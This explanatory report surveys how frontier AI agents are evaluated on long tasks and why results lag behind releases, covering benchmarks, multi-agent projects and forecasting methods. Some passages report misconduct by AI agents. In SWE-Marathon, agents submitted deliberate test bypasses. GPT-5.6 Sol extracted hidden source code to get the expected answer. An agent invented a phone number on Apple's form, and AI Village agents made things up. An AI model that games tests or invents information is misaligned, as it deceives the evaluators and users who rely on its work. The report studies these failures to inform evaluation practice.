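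| Solving the Navier–Stokes problem | Unreleased OpenAI model | 88 hours | About 10,000 | 130 billion output tokens | Staff steered the agents | Computer-checked proof |
| SWE-Marathon's 20 tasks | 13 combinations of model and scaffold | Up to 10 hours | 1 per run | 27 million tokens per run on average | None | Hidden tests |

### Rebuilding a program from the outside

In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original on any input and see the output. It also gets documentation and example tests, but no internet access. Its version must exactly reproduce the original's output on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the agent never sees. Epoch AI also explicitly told agents to cheat, to test whether the setup would prevent it, and none succeeded.

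Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI roughly estimates that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to do this without AI. Opus 4.7 spent $251 on the task, while many software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task. If it spent the money at a steady rate, it would have reached a $10 cap after 34 minutes, and the attempt would have counted as a failure.

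Even the 14-hour run counts as a failure under MirrorCode's rule that a task is solved only if every test passes. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and got one rare case in date handling wrong.

Seventeen of the 25 MirrorCode programs had at least one perfect run by some model, and another four had a run that passed more than 99% of the tests, according to the paper's overall results, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*. No single model did that well. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives solve rates of 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All the models rebuilt the small programs reliably and typically passed at least 90% of the tests for larger programs they failed to solve.

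It is unclear how large a program the agents can rebuild. The Decoder reports that no model fully solved any task in the large group. But in the passage Clark quotes, the paper lists pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code, among the programs Opus 4.7 rebuilt. Both accounts can be true if pkl was a near miss like gotree, which the paper describes as a success.

An agent worked on one of the largest tasks for 19 days, at a cost of $2,600. If The Decoder is right about the large tasks, that run fell short too. Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens per attempt, ten times the paper's limit for all but the large programs. But it stops every attempt after seven days, so a 19-day run would be cut off before the halfway point.

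The programs are all open source, so the models had probably seen the originals in training. Agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they seemed to remember. Epoch AI therefore thinks memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, though it can't rule out some effect. Memorisation is a bigger problem for the comparison with human engineers than for the point about budgets, because a model that partly remembered gotree still needed far more than $10 to rebuild it.

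### Two thousand sessions on one compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how he had 16 agents write a C compiler from scratch. (A compiler translates code that people write into instructions that a processor can run.) The agents worked on a shared body of code through nearly 2,000 sessions instead of one long one. The sessions cost $20,000 in total, or about $10 each, roughly what UK AISI paid for an average run in its 50-million-token tests. Each session built on the code that earlier ones had left behind, and standard tests leave out this build-up of work between sessions.

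The result was a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system's core for three families of processor. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports in a survey of such projects that the compiler also passed 99% of the GCC torture tests, a demanding suite for C compilers, and compiled large existing programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom.

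In the month Carlini published this, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for the same model, Opus 4.6. That is the length of task that one agent has even odds of completing in one session, but Carlini's result shows that the model can be used for much larger projects. Compilers suit this way of working unusually well, because an agent can compile an existing program, run it and see at once whether something is broken, so 16 agents can work for two weeks without a person telling them what to fix.

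The programs the compiler produces run more slowly than those from GCC, the standard free compiler, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. The agents seem to have stopped making progress at around 100,000 lines of code, because their bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked. The first person to file an issue on the project's public page reported that a "hello world" program, the simplest exercise in any language, did not compile. But Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Kapoor and colleagues think reactions were so divided because some people compared the compiler with what agents could do before and others compared it with professional work.

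Adding agents doesn't automatically add useful work. Cursor had a large group of agents write a web browser over a week, using about 3 billion tokens. The browser can display real websites, but it is far from production quality, and one user reported that it failed to build with 32 errors. When the agents had no hierarchy, only two or three were making effective progress at any time, and the project recovered after Cursor put them under a chain of command. A test of such a team therefore measures its organisation as well as the model.

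### When long runs go wrong

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 20 large software projects. The projects included rewriting Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, in another programming language, and building a copy of the messaging service Slack. Each would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Thirteen combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task five times, for a total of 1,300 runs, and each combination succeeded in fewer than 30% of its runs. According to ZenML, a software company, the best was Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code, which succeeded in 26%.

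Despite the benchmark's name, each run had a limit of 2 to 10 hours, so even the longest was too short for the gotree rebuild. Desai and colleagues classified 526 failures on a subset of the tasks and found that 31% were timeouts. The agents had trouble pacing themselves because they weren't told how long they had. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about what the same models could do in several days.

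More time might not have helped all of those agents, though, because an agent stuck in a loop would spend most of the extra hours repeating itself. In one run, an agent issued the same command 877 times in a row. With Claude Code, the success rate was 41.9% in the runs with the least repetition of this kind and 3.2% in those with the most. Terminus 2, the scaffold behind most of the timeouts that Desai and colleagues audited, was also the most repetitive, and 32% of its tool calls duplicated an earlier call in the same run.

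Desai and colleagues also found that runs that used more tokens didn't succeed more often. When they ranked the runs at each task by token use, the fifth with the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time and the fifth with the most 8.3%. With about 260 runs in each group, that is roughly 29 successes against 22, and the difference could easily be chance. A successful agent stops, while a failing one keeps going until its time runs out, so failure can cause high token use as well as result from it. None of the 71 Terminus 2 runs that needed their context compacted into a summary succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. That gap is too large to be chance, but runs that long were often already going badly, so compaction may not have caused the failures.

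Long runs also give agents time to look for ways around the test. In 13.8% of runs, an agent took at least one step towards cheating, and in 10.2% it submitted work containing a deliberate bypass. Among the models with the most runs, the rate of such submissions ranged from 26% for GPT-5.5 to 0.5% for Opus 4.7. MiniMax M2.7, which had fewer runs, submitted none. Desai and colleagues had built several layers of checks against bypasses, so none of those they found earned a passing score. Without such checks, evaluators could mistake a shortcut in a one-off demonstration for a new ability.

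Scores have changed since, but the newer figures use a different scale. Mercor (2026), a company that supplies AI training data, reported in August that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74% on an extension of the benchmark. This score includes credit for each part of a project that works, so an agent can reach 74% without finishing any project. Mercor also found faults, such as double-booked appointments, that would make some of the applications unusable for a business.

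Longer projects outside the benchmarks have stalled in similar ways. Claude spent about 80 hours stuck in a single cave while playing Pokémon over several weeks. In AI Village, where agents have pursued open-ended goals together for months at a cost of about $50,000 a year, they repeatedly made things up and got stuck in unproductive loops. Both projects began with 2025 models, and Kapoor and colleagues note that models from late 2025 did noticeably better in AI Village.

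A newer model isn't always better at a given task, however. In its July post, UK AISI reported that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks. Some of those reversals must be due to chance. If two equally good models each have a 50% chance of completing a task and try it five times, the newer one will do worse 38% of the time. Other reversals may be real, and a tester who has only one expensive run per model can't tell which are which.

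### Ten thousand agents on one problem

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can by constructing a vortex that spirals inwards and speeds up without limit, even though the outside force on the fluid stays smooth.

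OpenAI had begun training a new model on August 28. Four days later, after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium problems had been solved, staff set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others tried to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents then took about 50 hours to solve one of the easier problems, which was the same question for the Euler equations. These equations leave out the fluid's internal friction.

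At that point the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it. They also had Codex collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed these to the other groups. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

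Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would total 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. The true total is probably lower, because many agents joined partway through. They wrote about 130 billion tokens, roughly 675 times the output of all 1,300 SWE-Marathon runs. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

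No outside tester's session could have revealed this, because the model was a few days old and available only inside OpenAI. Even with access, a tester would have needed thousands of agents and several million dollars for one attempt at one task. The task could hardly have been in a benchmark, because benchmark designers normally include a reference solution and nobody had one. There was also no fixed system to test. Staff changed the model, the instructions and the number of agents in response to what the agents had found, whereas a standard test holds all of these constant.

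The Euler result is a better guide to what an outside group could afford. It took 100 agents 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours, which is under 1% of the Navier–Stokes total. OpenAI reported no Navier–Stokes result at a smaller scale, so outsiders can't tell whether 1,000 agents would have been enough, or whether a single agent might have reached the same result in a few months.

A computer has checked the proof, so accepting it doesn't require trusting OpenAI's account of how the agents found it. The account still matters for deciding what to credit to the model, because no group of agents appears to have solved the problem without the Euler solution and the shared ideas. Credit among people is also in dispute, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had already solved a related version of the Euler problem. OpenAI denies having seen their work, but it can't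 rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

OpenAI also disclosed what else it had tried, which is rare for this kind of result. Six of the Millennium Prize Problems were still open, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, and the result announced in September solved one of them, Navier–Stokes. This can't be read as a success rate of one in six, because staff took agents off the other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

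### Studying one long task closely

Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluations" for tests built around one or a few long, realistic tasks. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and they study the agent's logs closely instead of relying on a score. Carlini's compiler project and the Pokémon project both count, although they ran in closed environments.

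They argue that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. Scores can be too high because, as METR also points out, developers can train on the kinds of task that a computer can grade. Scores can be too low because an agent may fail when a website asks it to prove that it is human, or because the tester has to pay for hundreds of runs and can spend only a few dollars on each. Testers need that many runs to measure average performance, but to find out whether something is possible at all, they can spend the same money on one serious attempt.

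For their own test, Kapoor and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They chose a simple app because they were less interested in the programming than in the steps around it, such as certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's forms. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

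The ten-day run included less than an hour of building and submitting, and the rest was mostly waiting. Of the roughly $1,000 the agent spent, $25 went on development and submission and the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without prompting, the agent handed these checks to helper agents and kept shorter notes, which cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3. The number of days an agent runs is a poor measure of how much sustained work it can do, because it would make this run look far more demanding than the 14 hours on gotree.

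People intervened five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these interventions to Apple's rules or a crash in the scaffold, and one to the agent, which had lost track of login details it already had. They acknowledge that blaming the scaffold for the crash was a judgement call. The researchers also found in the logs that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. They had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged this. A pass-or-fail test would have recorded that Apple accepted the app, but not the interventions, the invented phone number or the app's sound switch, which did nothing.

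Such a test is hard to repeat. The internet changes, Apple's rules may change, and a later agent may find a full description of the test online. With one run per model, luck can easily outweigh any difference between two models. The logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so people reading them will miss things even with automated help. And if helpers record their interventions carelessly, readers can't separate the agent's work from the helpers' work.

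Selective reporting is harder to detect from outside. For most of the projects that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, the only account comes from the people who ran the experiment, several of whom work for companies that sell the model or the coding tool. Such a company has much more reason to publish a working compiler than to publish any failed projects that came before it.

One success is weak evidence of reliability. Suppose an agent has a probability p of completing a type of project. If the team makes only one attempt, a success is surprising, by the usual 5% standard, only if p is below 5%. If the team would have tried up to ten such projects and published whichever one worked, a success is surprising only if p is below about 0.5%, because 1 − (1 − 0.005)^10 is about 5%. In both cases, the success is real and proves that the project is possible.

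A single success can be enough for an early warning. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, because a spammer could submit hundreds of apps and would hardly mind if many failed. A business that needs one working compiler by a certain date has to know how often the model succeeds, and that takes repeated runs. MirrorCode's leaderboard makes three attempts at each of 30 tasks. Testing one model would cost about $23,000 if every attempt cost as much as the gotree run, and $234,000 if every attempt cost as much as the 19-day run. Three attempts also leave a lot of doubt about how reliably an agent can do any particular task, since an agent that succeeds 60% of the time has a better than one-in-five chance of succeeding all three times.

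## Why results arrive after the next model has shipped

In MirrorCode's longest run, an agent worked on one program for 19 days, which is a good part of the time between one model release and the next. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped develop the company's reasoning models, argues that developers can no longer find a model's limits before releasing it, because the model would have to run for too many weeks to reach them.

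### A month's run to learn about a month's work

Benchmark results usually appear as a grid with one number per model and test. Brown objects that the number depends on how long the model works. People often reply that each model should run until its score stops rising, but Brown says this no longer works in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), a podcast interview from June. GPT-3's plateau was easy to reach because the model could do little more with $10 million than with $10. In *RL for LLMs* (2026), a Stanford lecture, Brown puts OpenAI's o1 at seconds of work, o3 at minutes, the company's mathematical olympiad model at hours, and today's scaffolds at days or weeks.

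In the interview, Brown says that GPT-5.5 and similar models, given a reasonable scaffold, can work for weeks before levelling off on some benchmarks. He argues that the only way to be certain what a model can achieve in a month is to let it work for a month. By his account, OpenAI releases a model every two or three months, and pushing one to its limits takes about as long. At that pace, OpenAI would release two or three more models during a six-month run and four to six during a one-year run. A developer could hold a model back until the results were in, but competition discourages that. Buying more chips doesn't shorten a run much, because each step depends on the steps before it.

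Brown's best example is a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it a few weeks before the interview. Other people then got the disproof out of GPT-5.5, which was already public, by asking it to list possible approaches and telling it to explore a promising one. Brown guesses that a scaffold that tried every approach automatically would have cost between $1,000 and $100,000. GPT-5.5 may therefore have had this ability without anyone noticing. But the people steering it already knew the conjecture was false and could recognise a promising approach, which makes the search much easier.

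The evidence that performance can take weeks to plateau is weaker. Brown cites UK AISI's finding that scores were still rising at 100 million tokens, but says he hasn't set up a weeks-long run himself. He says extra time hardly helps with recalling facts, and that GPT-5.5 couldn't invent a better poker algorithm than his own even with a lot of time. On PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five hours. Brown also has a stake in the question, since he took it up after GPT-5.5 looked only slightly better than GPT-5.4 in the usual grid. However, his claim would matter for safety testing even if it held for only one dangerous ability.

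Safety tests typically cost under $100 per run, according to the slides for Brown's 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, while a government could easily spend $10 million. Developers' safety policies mostly don't specify a budget for these tests. Brown proposes updating the policies to cover realistic use with a lot of compute.

### How METR spends one to two weeks

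METR's standard test uses much shorter runs, but measuring one model's time horizon still takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first set up access to the model and learn how it behaves. For an unreleased model, they have to arrange access controls and debug unfamiliar behaviour in the interface. For an open model, they need a provider that runs it correctly and keeps no data, because many of the tasks are private.

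Staff next do elicitation on a small practice set, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then launch six runs of each task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in total. These should take around a day, but the infrastructure often breaks or a task needs repair, and METR has to restart some of them. Afterwards, staff check whether the model had enough tokens and review any runs that look like cheating before METR calculates the horizon.

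Most of the one to two weeks is therefore staff time. If single runs lasted a month, they would take longer than the staff work, and a crash on day 25 could add another month.

METR can't safely skip the review to save time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a commentator's page tracking METR's data, reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

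Metavert gives the resulting time horizons as about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate reported in November, the frontier would take over 16 months to advance that much. Publishing this model's result quickly, without the review, could therefore have misled readers more than waiting a year to publish a careful one.

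### From keeping up to falling behind

METR kept up with model releases reasonably well for most of the winter and spring. The table combines release months from Metavert's list with dates from METR's update log.

| Model | Release | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | December 19, 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | February 4, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | February 20, 2026 |
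| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | April 15, 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | April 10, 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | May 8, 2026 |

The estimate for Opus 4.6 took less than three weeks, and the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro took between six and eleven weeks. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was available well before Opus 4.6 replaced that model.

The updates stopped after May 8. In summer 2026, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. Metavert found all three still on that list on October 6, when GPT-5.5 was more than five months old. METR's next broad set of measurements, by Kinniment and colleagues, came out on November 20. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a figure for GPT-5.5 published that day would have come after three newer OpenAI models.

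METR says its list has gaps because its capacity is limited, and it warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models. Its old suite could also no longer measure the strongest models reliably, and the new one took months to build. The time needed to test a single model can't have been the main cause of the delay, because the 28 weeks between May 8 and November 20 are at least 14 times the minimum for one evaluation.

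Meanwhile, releases came faster. The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released new models within 72 hours in September. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, wrote in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Neon, released on November 18, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. METR would have needed at least four to eight weeks to measure those four models one after another, at one to two weeks each, leaving no time for any other company's models.

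Some of these releases are smaller, cheaper models that don't advance the frontier. Some tests are also quick. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work and published results online within days of GPT-6.2 Astra's release. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A tester can check models against that standard in a few days, but can't find out in that time what the same models could do in a month.

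### What a few months cost

If time horizons double every T months, a result that is d months old understates the current frontier by a factor of 2^(d/T). The table shows this factor for doubling times of 3.6 months, 131 days (METR's January estimate), and seven months (the long-run trend).

| Doubling time | Two weeks old | Three months old | Six months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.09 | 1.78 | 3.17 |
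| 131 days | 1.08 | 1.62 | 2.63 |
| 7 months | 1.05 | 1.35 | 1.81 |

A two-week test adds an error of less than 10% at any of these rates, far less than the usual uncertainty in a horizon. At the fastest rate, a result understates the frontier by a factor of about 1.8 after three months and about 3.2 after six. By the end of METR's 28-week gap, the factor would have reached about 3.5. The error comes from using an old result to describe the best models available now, though the result can still be right about the model tested.

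Frontier models also improve in jumps. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, up from 5. That is an increase of 2.4 times, while even the fastest trend predicts 1.6 over that period. Starting from Opus 4.5, Cotra forecast on January 14 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would stay below about 15. By early March, she considered the forecast much too conservative.

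Another forecast lasted only a few months. The Think Fast project used data up to April 2026, and its median prediction was that models working without written-out reasoning could exceed a time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of Astra, released in September, between 8 minutes and an hour on the same tasks. The range is wide because Astra solves nearly all of them, but even the lower end is above the forecast.

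### Delays before and after the test

The time a tester needs for a given model is one of three delays, and publishing is another. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered the four weeks up to March 16, 2026, and came out on May 19, more than two months later. Developers may also influence what is published. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which outside readers may never see. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

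The third delay is the time between a developer's first use of a model and its release to the public. According to Metavert's summary of the Frontier Risk Report, the best public models had an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, and METR judged that the companies' best internal models were probably at three to four hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the internal models were roughly four to five months ahead.

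The effects of these delays multiply. Internal models were 2 to 2.7 times ahead in March, and two more months of growth at the same rate multiplies that lead by 1.5. A reader who took the public figure on May 19 for the best inside the companies would have underestimated it by a factor of three to four. This estimate is rough, because METR's figures for internal models were judgements and the doubling time comes from later data.

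### Why an old model's result also ages

A model can become more useful after its test even if its developer never changes it. People write better scaffolds, as they did for GPT-5.5 and the Erdős conjecture. Brown also mentions a command called /goal, which makes an agent work towards a goal without further prompting. Some of the first runs took over a week, so people didn't realise how much the command mattered until a week after its release. A score from before that release measures the model with weaker tools than its users now have.

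Falling prices also quickly outdate any claim about what an attacker can afford. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, if a tester finds that an attack costs $100,000 in compute, the same result would cost about $7,700 a year later. Much of the fall can come from newer models that need less compute, so it doesn't mean that one old model gets 13 times cheaper to run.

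In his lecture, Brown suggests a much faster fall, from $1 million today to perhaps $100 next year. That is a factor of 10,000, which would take more than three and a half years at Epoch AI's average rate. The rate varies a lot, though. In one Epoch AI example, the price of scoring 75% on a test of doctoral-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, or at least 80-fold a year. Even at that rate, $1 million would fall only to about $12,000 in a year. Brown's broader point still holds with a slower fall. An expensive run on today's model gives early warning of what many people will be able to afford later, so it can be worth finishing after a successor has come out.

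Some questions need a slow method, whatever the price of compute. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether AI models helped 153 novices with biology in a real laboratory. It reports that the models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. An automated quiz could have tested the models in an afternoon, but it wouldn't have shown whether a beginner could carry out their advice with real equipment. Because the trial was slower, its results are good evidence about models from the middle of the previous year but only weak reassurance about any released since.

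### Earlier access, margins and borrowed results

The simplest remedy is to give testers a model sooner, which METR has long needed. When OpenAI released its first o1 models in September 2024, its *o1 System Card* reported that METR couldn't confidently estimate an upper limit for the models' abilities in the time it had access. A little work on the scaffold had already improved the results substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

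Two years later, METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and used five tasks. That is enough time for short runs and perhaps one week-long run, but not for the month that Brown describes. To allow a month, a developer would have to finish the model earlier or release it later. Testers can start on an unfinished version, but the final one may be stronger. For example, a later version of Mythos Preview did better on The Last Ones than an earlier one.

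Continuous testing avoids part of this problem by separating assessments from releases. METR's October assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, looked at how much AI was speeding up research across the company, including work that no outside user could see. Evaluators embedded in companies can repeat such assessments as models change. This shortens the wait for a conclusion, but not the time needed for a single month-long run, and the redactions limit how much of the reasoning others can check.

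A safety margin allows for growth in capability before a late result arrives. Suppose a company wants extra safeguards before any of its models reaches a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and wants each test result to remain usable for six months. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the measured horizon must be below 40 / 3.17, or about 12.6 hours. Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, would just pass, but its 95% confidence interval extended past 60 hours, so the measurement uncertainty is larger than the margin. Opus 4.5 would pass more convincingly, because the upper end of its interval is only about 10 hours in the current METR figures that Metavert lists. Margins work best while models are still well below the threshold, and they require a test that gives an informative upper limit.

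According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), its assessment of GPT-5 left a margin for later models by also considering whether near-future models could pose a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR expected that extending this approach to rapidly improving models would take considerable work.

METR could then apply that assessment's results to a successor. METR had concluded that further small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to create risks through automated AI research or through models copying themselves and surviving on their own. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed, METR judged it a low-risk incremental improvement, with no changes to its architecture, training incentives or means of acting that would alter the risk. Its estimated time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, 18% longer than GPT-5's.

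Reusing an earlier model's result saves time, but it works only if the new model is close to the old one. Outsiders can't tell from a model's name whether its training has changed, so they need information from the developer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was close to its predecessor. Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its estimated horizon, so a tester who reused the earlier result would have missed the jump.

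## Ways to estimate capability without running a model to its limit

Reusing a predecessor's result is one way to judge a model that nobody has had time to test fully. The table lists five others.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a capability curve | Cheap runs on the same tasks | A score at a larger budget | The curve keeps its shape |
| Forecasting from other scores | Release dates or results on other benchmarks | A score that nobody has measured yet | One general ability drives most scores |
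| Assessing a company from inside | Internal data and interviews | How much AI speeds up the company's research | Assessors can separate AI's effect from other causes |
| Records of real work | Tasks that employees give to agents | Success rates on ordinary work | The mix of tasks is known and stable |
| Timing people who use the model | Participants and a fixed task | How much faster people work with one model than another | The task resembles the work of interest |

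### Extending a curve from cheap runs

In UK AISI's cyber tests, success rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the token budget. This suggests that a tester could run a model with 1, 3 and 10 million tokens, plot the scores against the token budget on a logarithmic scale, and extend a straight line through them to estimate the score at 100 million. UK AISI is developing methods to forecast the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones, but in July 2026 it still listed whether this can work as an open question.

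Two invented models, tested on the same 100 tasks, show the difficulty:

| Token budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 20% |
| 3 million | 27% | 27% |
| 10 million | 35% | 35% |
| 30 million | 42% | 36% |
| 100 million | 50% | 36% |

Up to 10 million tokens, the two models solve the same tasks with the same number of tokens. Model A could solve many of the remaining tasks with more tokens, but Model B lacks a skill that nearly all of them require. Extending the straight line to 100 million tokens gives 50% for both models, which is right for A and 14 points too high for B. Repeating the shorter runs wouldn't distinguish the models, because their scores are identical up to 10 million tokens.

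The tester needs other evidence to tell whether the model lacked a skill or just ran out of tokens, such as logs showing whether the agent was still making progress when it stopped. It also helps to know how long the unsolved tasks would take a person, which UK AISI considers a useful predictor of the compute an agent needs in cybersecurity and software. If they would take 20 minutes each, 10 million tokens should have been plenty, and the model probably lacks a skill. If they would take 40 hours, the budget was probably too small. Human time is a weak guide for a single task, so this check works better on a group of tasks.

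UK AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by raising the budget until the range of tasks a model can solve stops growing. If a model can solve 40 tasks with 5 million tokens and 46 tasks with 10, 20 or 40 million, 10 million would be the minimum informative budget. With a smaller budget, a low score may only mean that the tester stopped too early.

However, a curve can level off and then rise again. No model completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who tried 5, 10 and 20 million tokens and counted only completed attacks would have seen a flat line at zero and might have stopped there. Giving credit for each completed step makes this mistake less likely.

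A measure of reach can also miss tasks that a model solves only occasionally. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within reach if the model solved it at least twice. If a larger budget gives a model a 20% chance on a task, it has only a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice in five runs. Reach can therefore seem to have stopped growing even though the model can now occasionally solve new tasks.

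*Infrathon* offers a crude test of extrapolation. Anyone who predicted the winner from the ranking a quarter of the way through would have picked GPT-6 Astra, but Claude Opus 5.5 won.

### Forecasting from other scores

A forecaster can also predict a score without running the model at all. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, did this in two steps. They first predicted a future model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, and then used the rating to predict its benchmark score:

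rating = c × (release date) + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × rating + b))

The rating rises in a straight line over time. The score follows an S-shaped curve, because it can't go below 0% or above 100%. Pimpale and colleagues fitted c and d to the best models at each date, and a and b to all the models.

To test the method, they fitted it to older models and predicted the results of newer ones, using 38 models in all. For the best models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates. These error estimates are rough because there were few such models. The six benchmarks also consisted mostly of exam-like questions, while the forecasts that mattered were about agents.

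One of those forecasts was for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Pimpale and colleagues made a low forecast for agents with a simple scaffold, limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens, and a high one based on the best public results. The gap between the two was already large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. For January 2026, they predicted 54% and 87%. (A summary in the paper's introduction gives 55% and 85% instead.)

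The high forecast was within the method's typical error of the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models available that January. The low forecast was about 20 points too low. The same model scored about 74% with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately bare scaffold from the benchmark's team. The limits differed from those in the forecast, but that alone would not easily explain such a large miss. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored recent gains from inference compute and might be too conservative.

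Even a correct forecast of a model's score can mislead people about how much of its work is acceptable. METR's *Notes* summarises a March 2026 finding that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench Verified's tests. If that applied to a model with a score of 81%, maintainers would accept only about 40% of its attempts.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). If two benchmarks have an α of 0.1 and difficulties of 150 and 170, a model that scores 73% on the easier one has a capability of about 160 and should score about 27% on the harder one.

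This works only as far as a single number can describe a model. A model that is unusually good at programming will do better than predicted on programming tests and worse on others. Combining benchmarks also doesn't remove the effect of token limits. If every benchmark stops its agents too early, the index doesn't measure what they would have done next.

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index with some internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. Estimates of how fast the index is rising depend on where an analyst thinks the trend changed. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the growth rate rose 1.86-fold if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it changed with Opus 4.6, the next release. The large jump to Claude Mythos Preview explains much of the difference, because it affects the estimate more when fewer other models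 are included after the starting point.

### Assessing a company from inside

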